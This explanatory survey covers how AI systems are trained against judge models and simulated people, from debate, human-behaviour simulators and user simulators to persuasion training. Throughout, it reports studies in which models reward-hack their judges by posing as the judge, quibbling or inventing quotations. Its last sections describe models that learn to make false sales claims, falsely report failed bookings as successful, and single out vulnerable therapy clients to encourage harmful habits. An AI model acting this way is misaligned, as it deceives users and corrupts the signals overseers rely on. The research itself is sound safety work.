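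*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate protects a weak judge during longer training. One Gemini model both solved mathematics problems and criticised the solutions, and a smaller, frozen Gemini model judged whether each solution was correct. The judge voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

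When the solver trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add comments written as if by the judge, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then stayed high. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers.

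Debate produced its own form of reward hacking. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, until the researchers imposed a 150-word limit. In some runs, they told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it still learned to quibble because it received more reward when the solver lost. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think current models will learn to exploit the judge in debate unless developers restrict what the models can say.

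A critic also helps only if it is better than the judge at spotting errors. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics on programming problems and logic puzzles without training any of the models. The critic made the judge substantially better at telling right answers from wrong ones in three of five pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to treat its objections as testimony instead of checking them. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

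All three experiments used questions with known answers. In the quarrel between Anna and Ben, one copy could argue that Ben's apology was sincere and another that it was evasive, and the judge would have to name a winner. But no passage or calculation would settle which was right, and the critic might understand Anna no better than the judge does. Debate would then reward the more convincing account of the conversation, which would train the copies to persuade a language model rather than to apologise.

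### How far to trust a higher score

A second judge, which developers often use to check for reward hacking, may not be enough to detect it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against judges that reason before scoring also did well with a separate "gold-standard" judge, but they did so by learning to write adversarial outputs, which earn high scores by exploiting the judge. These outputs also scored well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark that relies on a judge model. The paper warns against relying on a single judge or benchmark, even when the judge is a strong model.

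This weakens one argument by Yu and colleagues, because five judge models may share the same blind spots. Their human ratings are better evidence. These improved about half as much as the judge's scores, which gives a rough rule for reading similar results. OMAR's gains in conversation were not checked with human ratings, so the real improvement could be similar, much smaller or absent. When a gain is measured only by a judge, the safest conclusion is that the model has learned to produce conversations that the judge scores highly.

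Developers could detect the problem earlier by having people rate a sample of conversations at every stage of training and stopping when those ratings level off, even if the judge's are still rising. That would cost far less than having people rate everything. But in the SOTOPIA training studies, the human raters read the conversations without taking part in them. Only Anna can say whether she forgave Ben, though a reader can judge whether his apology sounds sincere.

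## How accurately models reproduce people

Asking Anna how she felt after every practice conversation would take too long, so a developer may use a model of human behaviour instead. Researchers have tested how well such models reproduce people's choices in psychology experiments, answers to survey questions and messages in conversations. A model can be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, it might predict how Anna votes but not how she will react to an apology.

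The difficulty also depends on whether the model must match a group or a particular person. Suppose 60% of a group answers yes to a question and 40% answers no. A model that answers yes at random 60% of the time reproduces the group's split, but it matches each member's answer only 52% of the time on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A system that practises selling cars to the public may need only a model of the group, whereas a system meant to reconcile Anna and Ben needs a model of each of them as individuals.

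### Choices in experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts what people choose in psychology experiments. The team collected more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, and rewrote each experiment as text. A transcript might state that a participant chose slot machine C and lost 8 points. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1, Meta's open 70-billion-parameter model, to predict only the participants' choices in the text.

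The researchers measured accuracy by averaging $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the choice a person actually made, so lower scores are better. On people whose data they had held back, Centaur scored 0.44 (a typical probability of 64% for the actual choice), compared with 0.58 (56%) for the original Llama and 0.56 (57%) for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

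The researchers also tested it on tasks outside its training data.

| New task | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice among three options, when similar training tasks had two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject missing from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

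Centaur also predicted people's behaviour well in new experiments on moral decisions and economic games. But its training data came largely from experiments on learning and decision-making. Binz and colleagues plan to add data from social psychology and details about participants, such as age and personality, that would help the model distinguish between individuals.

Critics argue that Centaur may fit the data without understanding the tasks. People often repeat or alternate their choices, so their earlier choices help predict the next one even without information about the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with one to always output the letter J. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models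 on all four tasks without instructions or with the misleading one, and on two tasks when given only the choices.

The result with the misleading order is weak evidence, because the transcript still showed the participant pressing other keys. Anyone trying to predict that participant would have ignored the order too. Centaur also did significantly worse in all three conditions than with the full text, so it apparently uses more than the earlier choices. This counts against the strongest version of the criticism, which *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) expresses as

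$$C_{t+1} \perp \{I, S, F\} \mid C_{1:t}$$

The strong version of the claim is that once the choices so far ($C_{1:t}$) are known, the instructions $I$, the stimuli $S$ and the feedback $F$ add no information about the next choice. A weaker version is that Centaur relies on the recurring layout of the text without using its meaning. Liu and Ding's experiment can't rule out the weaker version, because it did not vary layout and meaning separately.

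In self-play, the model must also generate every reply itself and continue from its own earlier replies, which is harder than predicting a real person's next choice. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur this way on three tasks. In one, which involved repeated choices between two slot machines, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8.

A model can have similar averages to people but behave differently. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that on the same task, Centaur did not adjust to the number of choices remaining the way people do. The paper also reports results on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. In this test, people must notice that the rule for sorting cards has changed. Centaur stuck to the old rule much more often than people did, and a model designed for the test predicted people better. The University of Bristol's *Professor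 Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and colleagues also found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times to be quite unlike people's.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) is more encouraging. Centaur's simulated choices helped find theories that also held for people. But the task was close to one in the training data, each choice was independent of the others, and participants got no feedback. The paper recommends using human participants for tasks further from the training data. Negotiation is much further from that data, because each offer depends on earlier ones and both sides react to each other.

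### Survey answers

Models can predict quite accurately how groups answer survey questions. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a system small enough to run on a laptop. On new questions from familiar kinds of survey, its predictions for groups of Europeans differed from the real answers by 0.045 in total variation, the measure used earlier to bound the loss from an imperfect simulator. The error was 0.051 for a statistical model based on demographics and 0.056 for the national figure. The national figure therefore provided most of the accuracy, and the system reduced the remaining error by about a fifth. An error of 0.045 is small for one question, but by the earlier bound, the same error on each of ten replies could eliminate nearly the whole reward.

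To predict how a particular person will respond, a model needs more than their age, sex and region. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues built simulations of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The simulations then predicted those people's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes.

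People don't always agree with themselves, so the researchers had participants answer again two weeks later and adjusted for their consistency:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of the person's answers that the model matched}}{\text{share of answers that the person repeated}}$$

The simulations reached about 85% on this measure. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that this figure is not a raw rate of agreement. For example, if a person repeats 80% of their answers, a model that matches 68% of that person's answers scores 85%. The paper also notes that simulations given only demographic facts reached about 70%, so the interviews added roughly 15 points.

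Normalised accuracy is a reasonable measure of how close a model comes to what is possible. But someone who has to deal with a person's actual answer needs the raw accuracy, which is lower. These results with GPT-4o suggest that accuracy can also look good on a question where most people give the same answer.

| Question about government spending | Raw accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
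|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 70% | 91% | 0.36 |
| Conditions for Black Americans | 64% | 84% | 0.67 |
| Space exploration | 33% | 45% | 0.17 |

The model matched more answers on health than on conditions for Black Americans, but on health it was worse at predicting who would give a higher or lower answer, which is what correlation measures. If nearly everyone wants more spending on health, a model can match most answers by always giving that one. Correlation matters more for a negotiator, which has to predict how one buyer differs from another.

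A simulation of a particular person is often called a *digital twin*. TwinVoice, a later test, gives a model someone's earlier messages and asks it to choose the reply that best fits that person. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* that GPT-5.4 chose correctly 64% of the time. Recognising a person's reply in a list is presumably easier than writing it.

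In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) had *base models*, which have finished pretraining but have not been trained as assistants, write a first-person life story for an invented person and then answer as that person. Their answers matched Pew Research Center surveys more closely than those from earlier ways of assigning a persona. The models also reproduced people's tendency to favour their own political party in games about sharing money. This method improves the match with a population, but an invented person can't stand in for a specific person like Anna.

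Simile, a company that Park co-founded, sells simulations of human behaviour. Such firms have a commercial reason to present accuracy favourably, and a normalised 85% sounds better than the raw figure. Much market research needs only group-level answers, so a product could satisfy its customers and still be a poor practice partner.

### Why assistants make poor stand-ins for users

The easiest way to simulate a user in conversation is to tell an ordinary chatbot to act as one. But developers train chatbots to give clear, complete and agreeable answers, while real users type as little as they can, reveal what they want bit by bit and insist on getting it. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested how well chatbots imitate users.

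In one test, GPT-4o played a user who asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o tried to answer its own question about 61% of the time. In another test, the assistant suggested doing something else, and GPT-4o kept to its original request only 71% of the time. It also hardly ever ended a conversation at the point where the real user had.

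A model that is better as an assistant can be worse at imitating users. Naous and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next word fragment, on messages that people wrote. A perplexity of 20 is like choosing among 20 equally likely fragments. A Llama assistant with one billion parameters had a perplexity of 21 on users' messages, while one with eight billion had 36. Kang also found that base models predict human messages better than assistants do, and argues that many reported failures of simulation come from using assistants instead of base models.

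### Training on real users' messages

Naous and colleagues then trained a model, UserLM-8b, to simulate a user. They began with about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted, leaving out the details. They trained a base model with eight billion parameters to write the user's messages, given the summary and the conversation so far. It also learned to end the conversation where the user had.

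The model's perplexity was 7.4 on conversations from a different collection. An AI detector gave its opening messages an average 80% chance of being written by a person, compared with 90% for real users and 3% for GPT-4o. The model kept to its original request 95% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o on the same test.

As the assistant on coding and mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues take the lower score as a more realistic estimate, and it may be, but a confused simulator would also lower the score. UserLM-8b often added demands that weren't in the task, such as a particular name for a function. Real users do this too, but none attempted the same problems in the experiment, so it can't show which score is closer to the one GPT-4o would get with real users.

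### A reward for passing as the real user

Training on real messages rewards a model for predicting the exact words a user wrote, although the user could have written many other things. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, instead rewarded a model for passing as the user. A judge model sees someone's earlier messages and two candidates for the next one, one real and one generated. It gives a score $s$ from 1, if the real message seems much more likely to be the user's, to 7, if the generated one does. The reward is

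$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

A tie, with $s=4$, earns 0.5. The limit of 5 caps the reward at 0.67, however convinced the judge is. Wang and colleagues added the limit because in early trials the model learned to look more human to the judge than real people did, which is a form of reward hacking.

They then asked 360 people to choose which of two messages the real user had written. The table shows how often people chose the generated message, so 50% means they could not tell the messages apart.

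| Training | Chats with an AI assistant | Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% | 41% |
| Imitation, then reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Imitation, then reward for passing as the user | 57% | 50% |

The margins of error are about 5 points. The new reward did help in chats, where people chose the generated message more often than the real one. But fooling people about a single message is a fairly low standard. Imitation alone had already reached 49%, so people had trouble with this test before any reinforcement learning, and they were generally worse at it than Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that judged the results.

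Sounding like a person is also different from predicting what the person will do. In one comparison, a judge model scored how much of the real message's content the generated message captured, and a version of the trained simulator scored about 5% on chats. In one of the paper's examples, the real user changed the subject and every model continued with the old one. A simulated buyer can sound exactly like the real buyer and still accept an offer that the real buyer would have refused. Wang and colleagues did not test negotiation. They also warn that a simulator may learn to exploit its judge's blind spots instead of becoming more human.

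### Learning from comments

A score can show that a simulator's message was unconvincing but not why, so Sun and colleagues trained a model called DITTO with written comments too. DITTO writes a draft, and a judge model scores it and explains what was wrong, for instance that a seller kept repeating dismissive remarks. DITTO then writes a second version using the comments. Training reinforces the better attempts among all the drafts and revisions, so that DITTO eventually writes improved versions without the comments.

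Sun and colleagues tested DITTO, an eight-billion-parameter model, on ten tasks. It averaged 0.726, compared with 0.533 before training and 0.663 for GPT-5.4, which it beat on six of the ten. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data reached 0.678, so the comments account for about a quarter of the improvement. The comments helped more on TwinVoice, where DITTO scored 61%, compared with 47% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 43% before training. Each evaluation used only 100 examples, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

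The average mixes two goals that can conflict. Some tasks measure resemblance to people, such as writing messages like a user's or choosing the wrong answer a confused student would choose. Others measure skill, such as working out who believes what in a story or reaching a goal in SOTOPIA. A model that never misjudged other people's beliefs would do better on the skill tasks but would be less like a person. DITTO's largest advantage over GPT-5.4 was in writing users' messages, but the two scored about the same on students' mistakes (56% for DITTO and 57% for GPT-5.4). Benchmarks and judge models supplied these scores, and the main evaluation involved no human raters.

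### The measured gap between simulated and real users

To compare simulators directly with people, researchers need both to do the same tasks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. They had 451 people play the customer, then had 31 simulators do the same, with GPT-5.2 as the service agent each time. If simulated customers do something at a rate $M$ and people do it at a rate $H$, the score for that behaviour is

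$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H} \times 100$$

Equal rates score 100. The table applies the formula to GPT-4o as the customer.

| Share of customer's messages | People | GPT-4o | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| Trying a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

Zhou and colleagues built an index from scores like these and from comparisons of how often the agent succeeded and how customers rated it. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

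The simulators made the agent's job too easy. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulators, which gave all the details at once and rarely complained. The simulators also rated the agent more highly than people did, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings higher by 18% of the scale. The true gap may be larger, because the people in the study were playing assigned roles, and someone who has really lost money on a flight is likely to be angrier.

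When Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write instructions for GPT-5-mini to behave more like a person, some of its habits became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attributed the agent's low success rate with UserLM-8b to the simulator's difficulty in following complex instructions rather than to realism. This supports the more sceptical reading of GPT-4o's lower score with UserLM-8b.

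A simulator can also match people's average behaviour without matching their variety. If half of users are curt and half are chatty, a simulator that is always moderately friendly matches the average but doesn't resemble any of them. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) measured this by comparing 24 simulators with the real users in 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. The simulators pursued the same goals as the real users. A language model described the user's behaviour in every conversation, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour.

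They then compared how often real users ($P$) and simulated users ($Q$) fell into each group, using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \parallel M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows if the simulator misses behaviour that real users show or invents behaviour that they don't. Two sets of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The best simulator on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246, almost nine times as much. On writing, it differed by 0.466, while UserLM-8b did better at 0.411, but UserLM-8b's training data overlapped with the test conversations.

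On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced some demanding behaviour well, such as rejecting a proposed solution and pointing out errors. It failed to reproduce users who were terse and gave orders, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that are rare among real users. Using descriptions of their behaviour, a simple classifier could distinguish any of the simulators from real users at least 90.9% of the time.

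Many of the simulators were much closer to each other than to people. A system that does well with several of them may therefore have passed nearly the same test several times. Mixing simulators that behave differently helped a little. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the gap on coding to 0.226.

No simulator is best on every task. HumanLM, a model trained to simulate people's opinions, matched real users about as closely as Gemini 3.1 Pro did on coding, but it scored only 46.9 on the customer-service index. A developer training a model to negotiate would have to test the simulator on negotiation, whatever its score on other tasks.

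### Predicting reactions to unusual tactics

Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary behaviour. A simulator can do well on such tests and still be wrong about the rare moves that training favours, as the ultimatum game showed.

The dispute over Centaur suggests one way this could happen. Suppose that 90% of buyers who have refused two offers also refuse the third, whichever of the usual things the seller says. A simulator that relies only on the buyer's earlier replies will predict a refusal and be right 90% of the time. Suppose also that admitting to a fault in the car, which hardly any seller in the data did, would persuade 40% of these buyers. The simulator would still give them a 10% chance of accepting, because it ignores what the seller says. Admitting the fault would then bring no advantage in training, so the model being trained would never learn to do it.

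The same simulator would also fail to discourage a bad tactic. If the seller insulted the buyer, a real buyer would walk out, but the simulated one would be as likely to accept the offer as before.

Prompted assistants respond to what the other side says, but they often agree too readily. A system that practises against them may learn that pressure works. The agents trained by Lewis and colleagues, for example, learned to repeat their demands to a partner that gave in. Such a system will also get little practice with angry people. This may help explain why the assistant that Suh and colleagues trained against a prompted simulator barely improved with real users.

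More human-sounding messages don't fix this, because a simulator can copy a buyer's spelling and impatience and still be wrong about what would change the buyer's mind. A more useful test would follow Binz and colleagues, who kept whole types of experiment out of Centaur's training data. Developers could remove every conversation in which a seller used a certain tactic, train the simulator on the rest, and check whether it predicts how the tactic changed people's decisions. The test could only cover tactics already tried on people.

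## Training against simulated people and testing on real ones

A more direct way to judge a simulator is to train a system against it and then let real people use the system. Suh and colleagues did this, and their study is the clearest evidence on version (c) of the proposal. They trained copies of one assistant and varied only the simulator, so any difference between the copies should come from the simulator.

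### One assistant, several simulators

The assistant was a small Qwen model with three billion parameters. In each practice conversation, the simulated user had a goal that the assistant didn't know, such as making a text more concise. The conversation ran for at most five rounds. Two judge models that knew the goal then scored the assistant from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores was its reward.

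All the simulators in the main comparison started from the same Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The basic prompted simulator had two variants meant to be more realistic. One opened with a message from a real user, and the other took on a personality, such as an impatient one. The fine-tuned simulator learned to write users' messages from about 269,000 real conversations with ChatGPT.

In the user study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Two anonymous assistants answered each message side by side. The participant chose the better answer, and the conversation continued from there for at least five rounds.

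| Comparison | First assistant's win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with prompted simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with prompted simulator | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training the assistant with the prompted simulator made no detectable difference to participants, but training it with the fine-tuned simulator helped. Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and natural, though some found it too wordy when they wanted something short. They often found the one trained with the prompted simulator stiff and thought it used too many bullet points.

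The improvement is modest, since people still preferred the untrained assistant about two times in five. The study also tested only help with writing, which didn't require the assistant to change anyone's mind. It therefore supports the claim that practice with a realistic simulator can improve a system's performance with real people, but not that it can make the system more skilled than humans.

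A second test used 1,024 real conversations held out of training. Each assistant wrote the next reply, and three new judge models checked it against a list of requirements. The untrained assistant met 51.1% of them. Training with the prompted simulator raised this to 53.6%, the two more realistic variants to 56.6% and 57.7%, and the fine-tuned simulator to 61.5%. Unlike the user study, this test may favour the fine-tuned simulator, which learned from other conversations in the same collection.

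The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the prompted one was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points, with no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Training seems to have changed how the assistant handled the user's wishes while leaving its problem-solving ability about the same.

Making the simulator larger helped only when it had learned from real users. On the same 1,024 conversations, newer prompted models with 14 and 32 billion parameters produced assistants that met 57.5% and 59.2% of the requirements, neither significantly better than the 57.7% from the original model with the same instructions. Fine-tuned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters produced assistants that met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger prompted model writes more fluently without behaving any more like a user.

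### Unfamiliar simulators as a cheaper test

User studies are slow, so the researchers also tried a faster test, in which each assistant talked to simulators it had not trained with. The scores below are out of 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with prompted simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
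| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator, based on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants did equally well when tested with the prompted simulator, but the one that had trained with that simulator scored about ten points lower than the other when tested with either fine-tuned simulator. In a related comparison, the gap widened as the conversations went on.

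Longer conversations are harder to simulate, and *PRISM-X* (2026), which compares human and simulated users, offers one reason why. It reports that real users flatter a model less than it flatters them, whereas simulated users flatter it more, starting with their second message. Simulated users also kept seeking a close relationship however the model responded. With real people, each side's friendliness affected the other's. A system can't learn what makes people warm to it or cool towards it from a partner that is equally warm whatever the system does.

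The test with simulators ranked the assistants in much the same order as people did, but it exaggerated the improvement. The assistant trained with the prompted simulator scored 12 points higher than the untrained one with both fine-tuned simulators, yet people saw no difference between the two assistants. Some of those 12 points may come from reward hacking, because the judge models that scored this test also supplied the reward in training. Better scores with unfamiliar simulators are therefore encouraging, but people may still notice no improvement.

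Suh and colleagues also suggest a way to limit the errors a simulator makes when training leads the assistant beyond the simulator's data. Developers would start each practice conversation partway through a real one and simulate only a few more turns, so that errors had less time to build up. But an assistant trained on such short exchanges may never learn that asking a question now helps later, which is the kind of planning practice is supposed to teach.

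### A more difficult practice partner

Frontier models are also poor practice partners, because they make the job too easy. *MIMESIS*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Phan, Huynh and colleagues, reports that a GPT-5.5 service agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users, but with 82.4% to 84.4% of users played by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two small Qwen models without special training made the job too hard, and the agent succeeded with only about 48% of the users they played.

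The 63.6% figure for real users also appears in the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues, where the agent was GPT-5.2. If it comes from that study, some of the gap is due to GPT-5.5 being a better agent rather than to easier customers. A simulator tuned to match 63.6% would then be harder on GPT-5.5 than real customers are.

Phan and colleagues built their own simulator, also called MIMESIS, from a Qwen model with nine billion parameters. It first learned to predict users' next messages from 21.2 million examples. It then trained on 2,155 conversations in which the users had also written down why they sent each message and what they thought of the answers. This taught the simulator to write a private thought, hidden from the agent it talks to, before each message.

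In training, the simulator also played uncooperative users. GPT-5.6 searched the 2,155 conversations for uncooperative behaviour and sorted it into 13 kinds. The most common, at 40.7% of cases, was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned. Adding requirements after the assistant had made progress accounted for 13.4%, and not properly answering a clarifying question for 11.1%. Some users contradicted themselves, and some blamed the assistant for not guessing what they had left out.

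In reinforcement learning, the simulator played customers who each had one of these behaviours, except for a third who had none. GPT-5.5 scored how clearly the behaviour appeared ($e$), whether it came at a suitable moment ($p$), how natural it was ($n$) and whether it fitted the facts of the case ($c$). The reward was

$$r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c}{5}$$

and it was cut in half if the simulator described the behaviour instead of acting it out. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a customer who is clearly difficult at the right moment and consistent with the facts, but completely unnatural, still earns 0.8. So the formula pushes harder towards difficulty than towards realism. The simulator's other training tasks may correct for this, and it did much better than frontier models on a benchmark that compares whole conversations with real ones.

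The researchers then froze the simulator and used it to train an agent. The eight tasks came from *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and included planning a trip, guessing what the user is thinking of and changing the user's mind. Three were used only for testing.

The simulator's private thoughts also served as coaching. Suppose the agent is selling a car, and the simulated buyer says "I'll think about it" while privately worrying about the mileage. A coaching model reads the thought and the reply, then writes a short note saying that the agent should have brought up the mileage. A copy of the agent reads the note and recalculates how likely each word fragment of the agent's original response was. If the note multiplies a fragment's probability by $q$, training reinforces that fragment with weight

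$$g = \frac{q^{\beta}}{1+q^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how sensitive the weight is. With $\beta=1$, a fragment that becomes three times as likely gets a weight of 0.75, one that doesn't change gets 0.5, and one that becomes half as likely gets 0.33. The agent thus learns which parts of its response suited the buyer's hidden concern, although it will never see such notes when it talks to anyone.

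Phan and colleagues tested the trained agents with nine simulators not used in training, including frontier models and simulators built by other researchers. Agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user scored 26.10 on average. Those trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.54, and coaching raised this to 31.09. The ranking was the same with every simulator.

They did not test the trained agents with people. The study by Suh and colleagues gives some reason to expect the gains to carry over, because MIMESIS learned from real users, as did the simulator that worked in that study. But the study also shows that gains with unfamiliar simulators can disappear with people. The coaching adds another risk, because the simulator generates the private thoughts, and they may not match what real people think. For example, if real buyers who say "I'll think about it" are mostly worried about the price, the agent will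 have learned to reassure them about the wrong thing.

### When people are easier than the simulator

Qian and colleagues tested their trained models with people in two guessing games. In one, the model asks questions to find out what the user is thinking of. A trained model with four billion parameters succeeded 61% of the time when GPT-4o played the user and 78% of the time with people. A larger model succeeded 56% of the time with GPT-4o and 78% with people. In the other game, the model has to work out the hidden story behind a strange event. The smaller model scored 0.18 with GPT-4o and 0.30 with people.

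The games were easier with people than with GPT-4o because people treated them as a joint effort. GPT-4o usually gave short answers such as "yes", "no" or "maybe", while one person volunteered that an event had happened in the past, "but not that far". In customer service, however, real users were harder than simulated ones. A developer therefore can't correct for a simulator's errors by assuming that people will always be more difficult.

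This test can't show whether training helped, because no untrained model played with people. Any model might have done better with a partner who gave hints.

The results for persuasion were weaker, even in simulation. In this task, a simulated user starts out strongly agreeing with a claim, and the model earns a sixth of a point for each of up to six steps towards strong disagreement. With the training method that did best overall, the four-billion-parameter model's persuasion score rose only from 0.40 to 0.46, whereas its trip-planning score rose from 0.14 to 0.51. The trained eight-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 on persuasion, the same as an untrained model with 14 billion parameters. All the trained models had first learned to imitate GPT-4o, so no gain can be credited entirely to reinforcement learning.

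### When the simulated person supplies the reward

The persuasion task differs from the writing study in who decides the reward. Suh and colleagues used separate judge models, so their assistant got no reward for pleasing the simulated user unless the judges approved. If the reward is the simulated person's own decision, training rewards anything that changes that decision, including a lie.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what models learn under such a reward. They trained two models with eight billion parameters, one Llama and one Qwen, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. For every product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played them all from short character descriptions, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The model then learned to imitate the winning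 messages. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict what the simulated people had thought of both messages.

The models were instructed to stay faithful to the facts, and GPT-4o checked how often they did not. The table gives results for the second version of the training. In the first two rows, "false claims" means misleading sales claims, and in the others it means numbers that do not appear in the source text.

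| Task and model | Win rate against untrained model | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. In one, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The paper's abstract reports the changes as percentages of the starting rate, so the last row appears as a rise of 188.6%. That rise is large in absolute terms too. But the 14% rise for Llama in sales amounts to about three more pitches with false claims per thousand, and repeated checks of the untrained model's pitches differed by more than that.

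At least some of what the models learned was specific to the simulated people they practised on. When El and Zou replaced the characters with people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, the models still learned to win, and misleading sales claims and populist language still became more common. But invented numbers in election messages did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

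The researchers then showed 49 pairs of product descriptions to 38 people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), almost exactly the rate in simulation. The evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests, because the analysis treats the choices as independent even though each person made about 25 of them. A prompted simulator still seems to have worked here, although one failed in the writing study. One likely reason is that each simulated customer made a single choice, so errors couldn't build up over a conversation.

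Misleading claims appeared in 2.6% of pitches, so only about one of the 49 in this test would have contained any. The test therefore doesn't show that deception increases sales. People must have preferred the trained model's descriptions mostly for other reasons, perhaps because they were livelier.

### Learning whom to mislead

An earlier experiment produced much worse behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the booking system failed when the model tried to book a ticket for the user. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, simulated therapy clients wanted approval for habits such as drug use,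 and the model learned to give it.

The researchers next made only a small share of the therapy clients reward harmful advice. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to recognise these clients from their descriptions and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else good advice. The model earns more approval by treating the two groups differently. If 980 of 1,000 clients reward good advice and 20 reward harmful advice, giving everyone good advice earns 980 approvals, while giving each group the advice it rewards earns all 1,000.

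Telling people apart would also help a fundraiser choose the right approach for each donor. The same training can teach a system to adapt to people and to pick out the ones it can mislead, because both earn the same reward.

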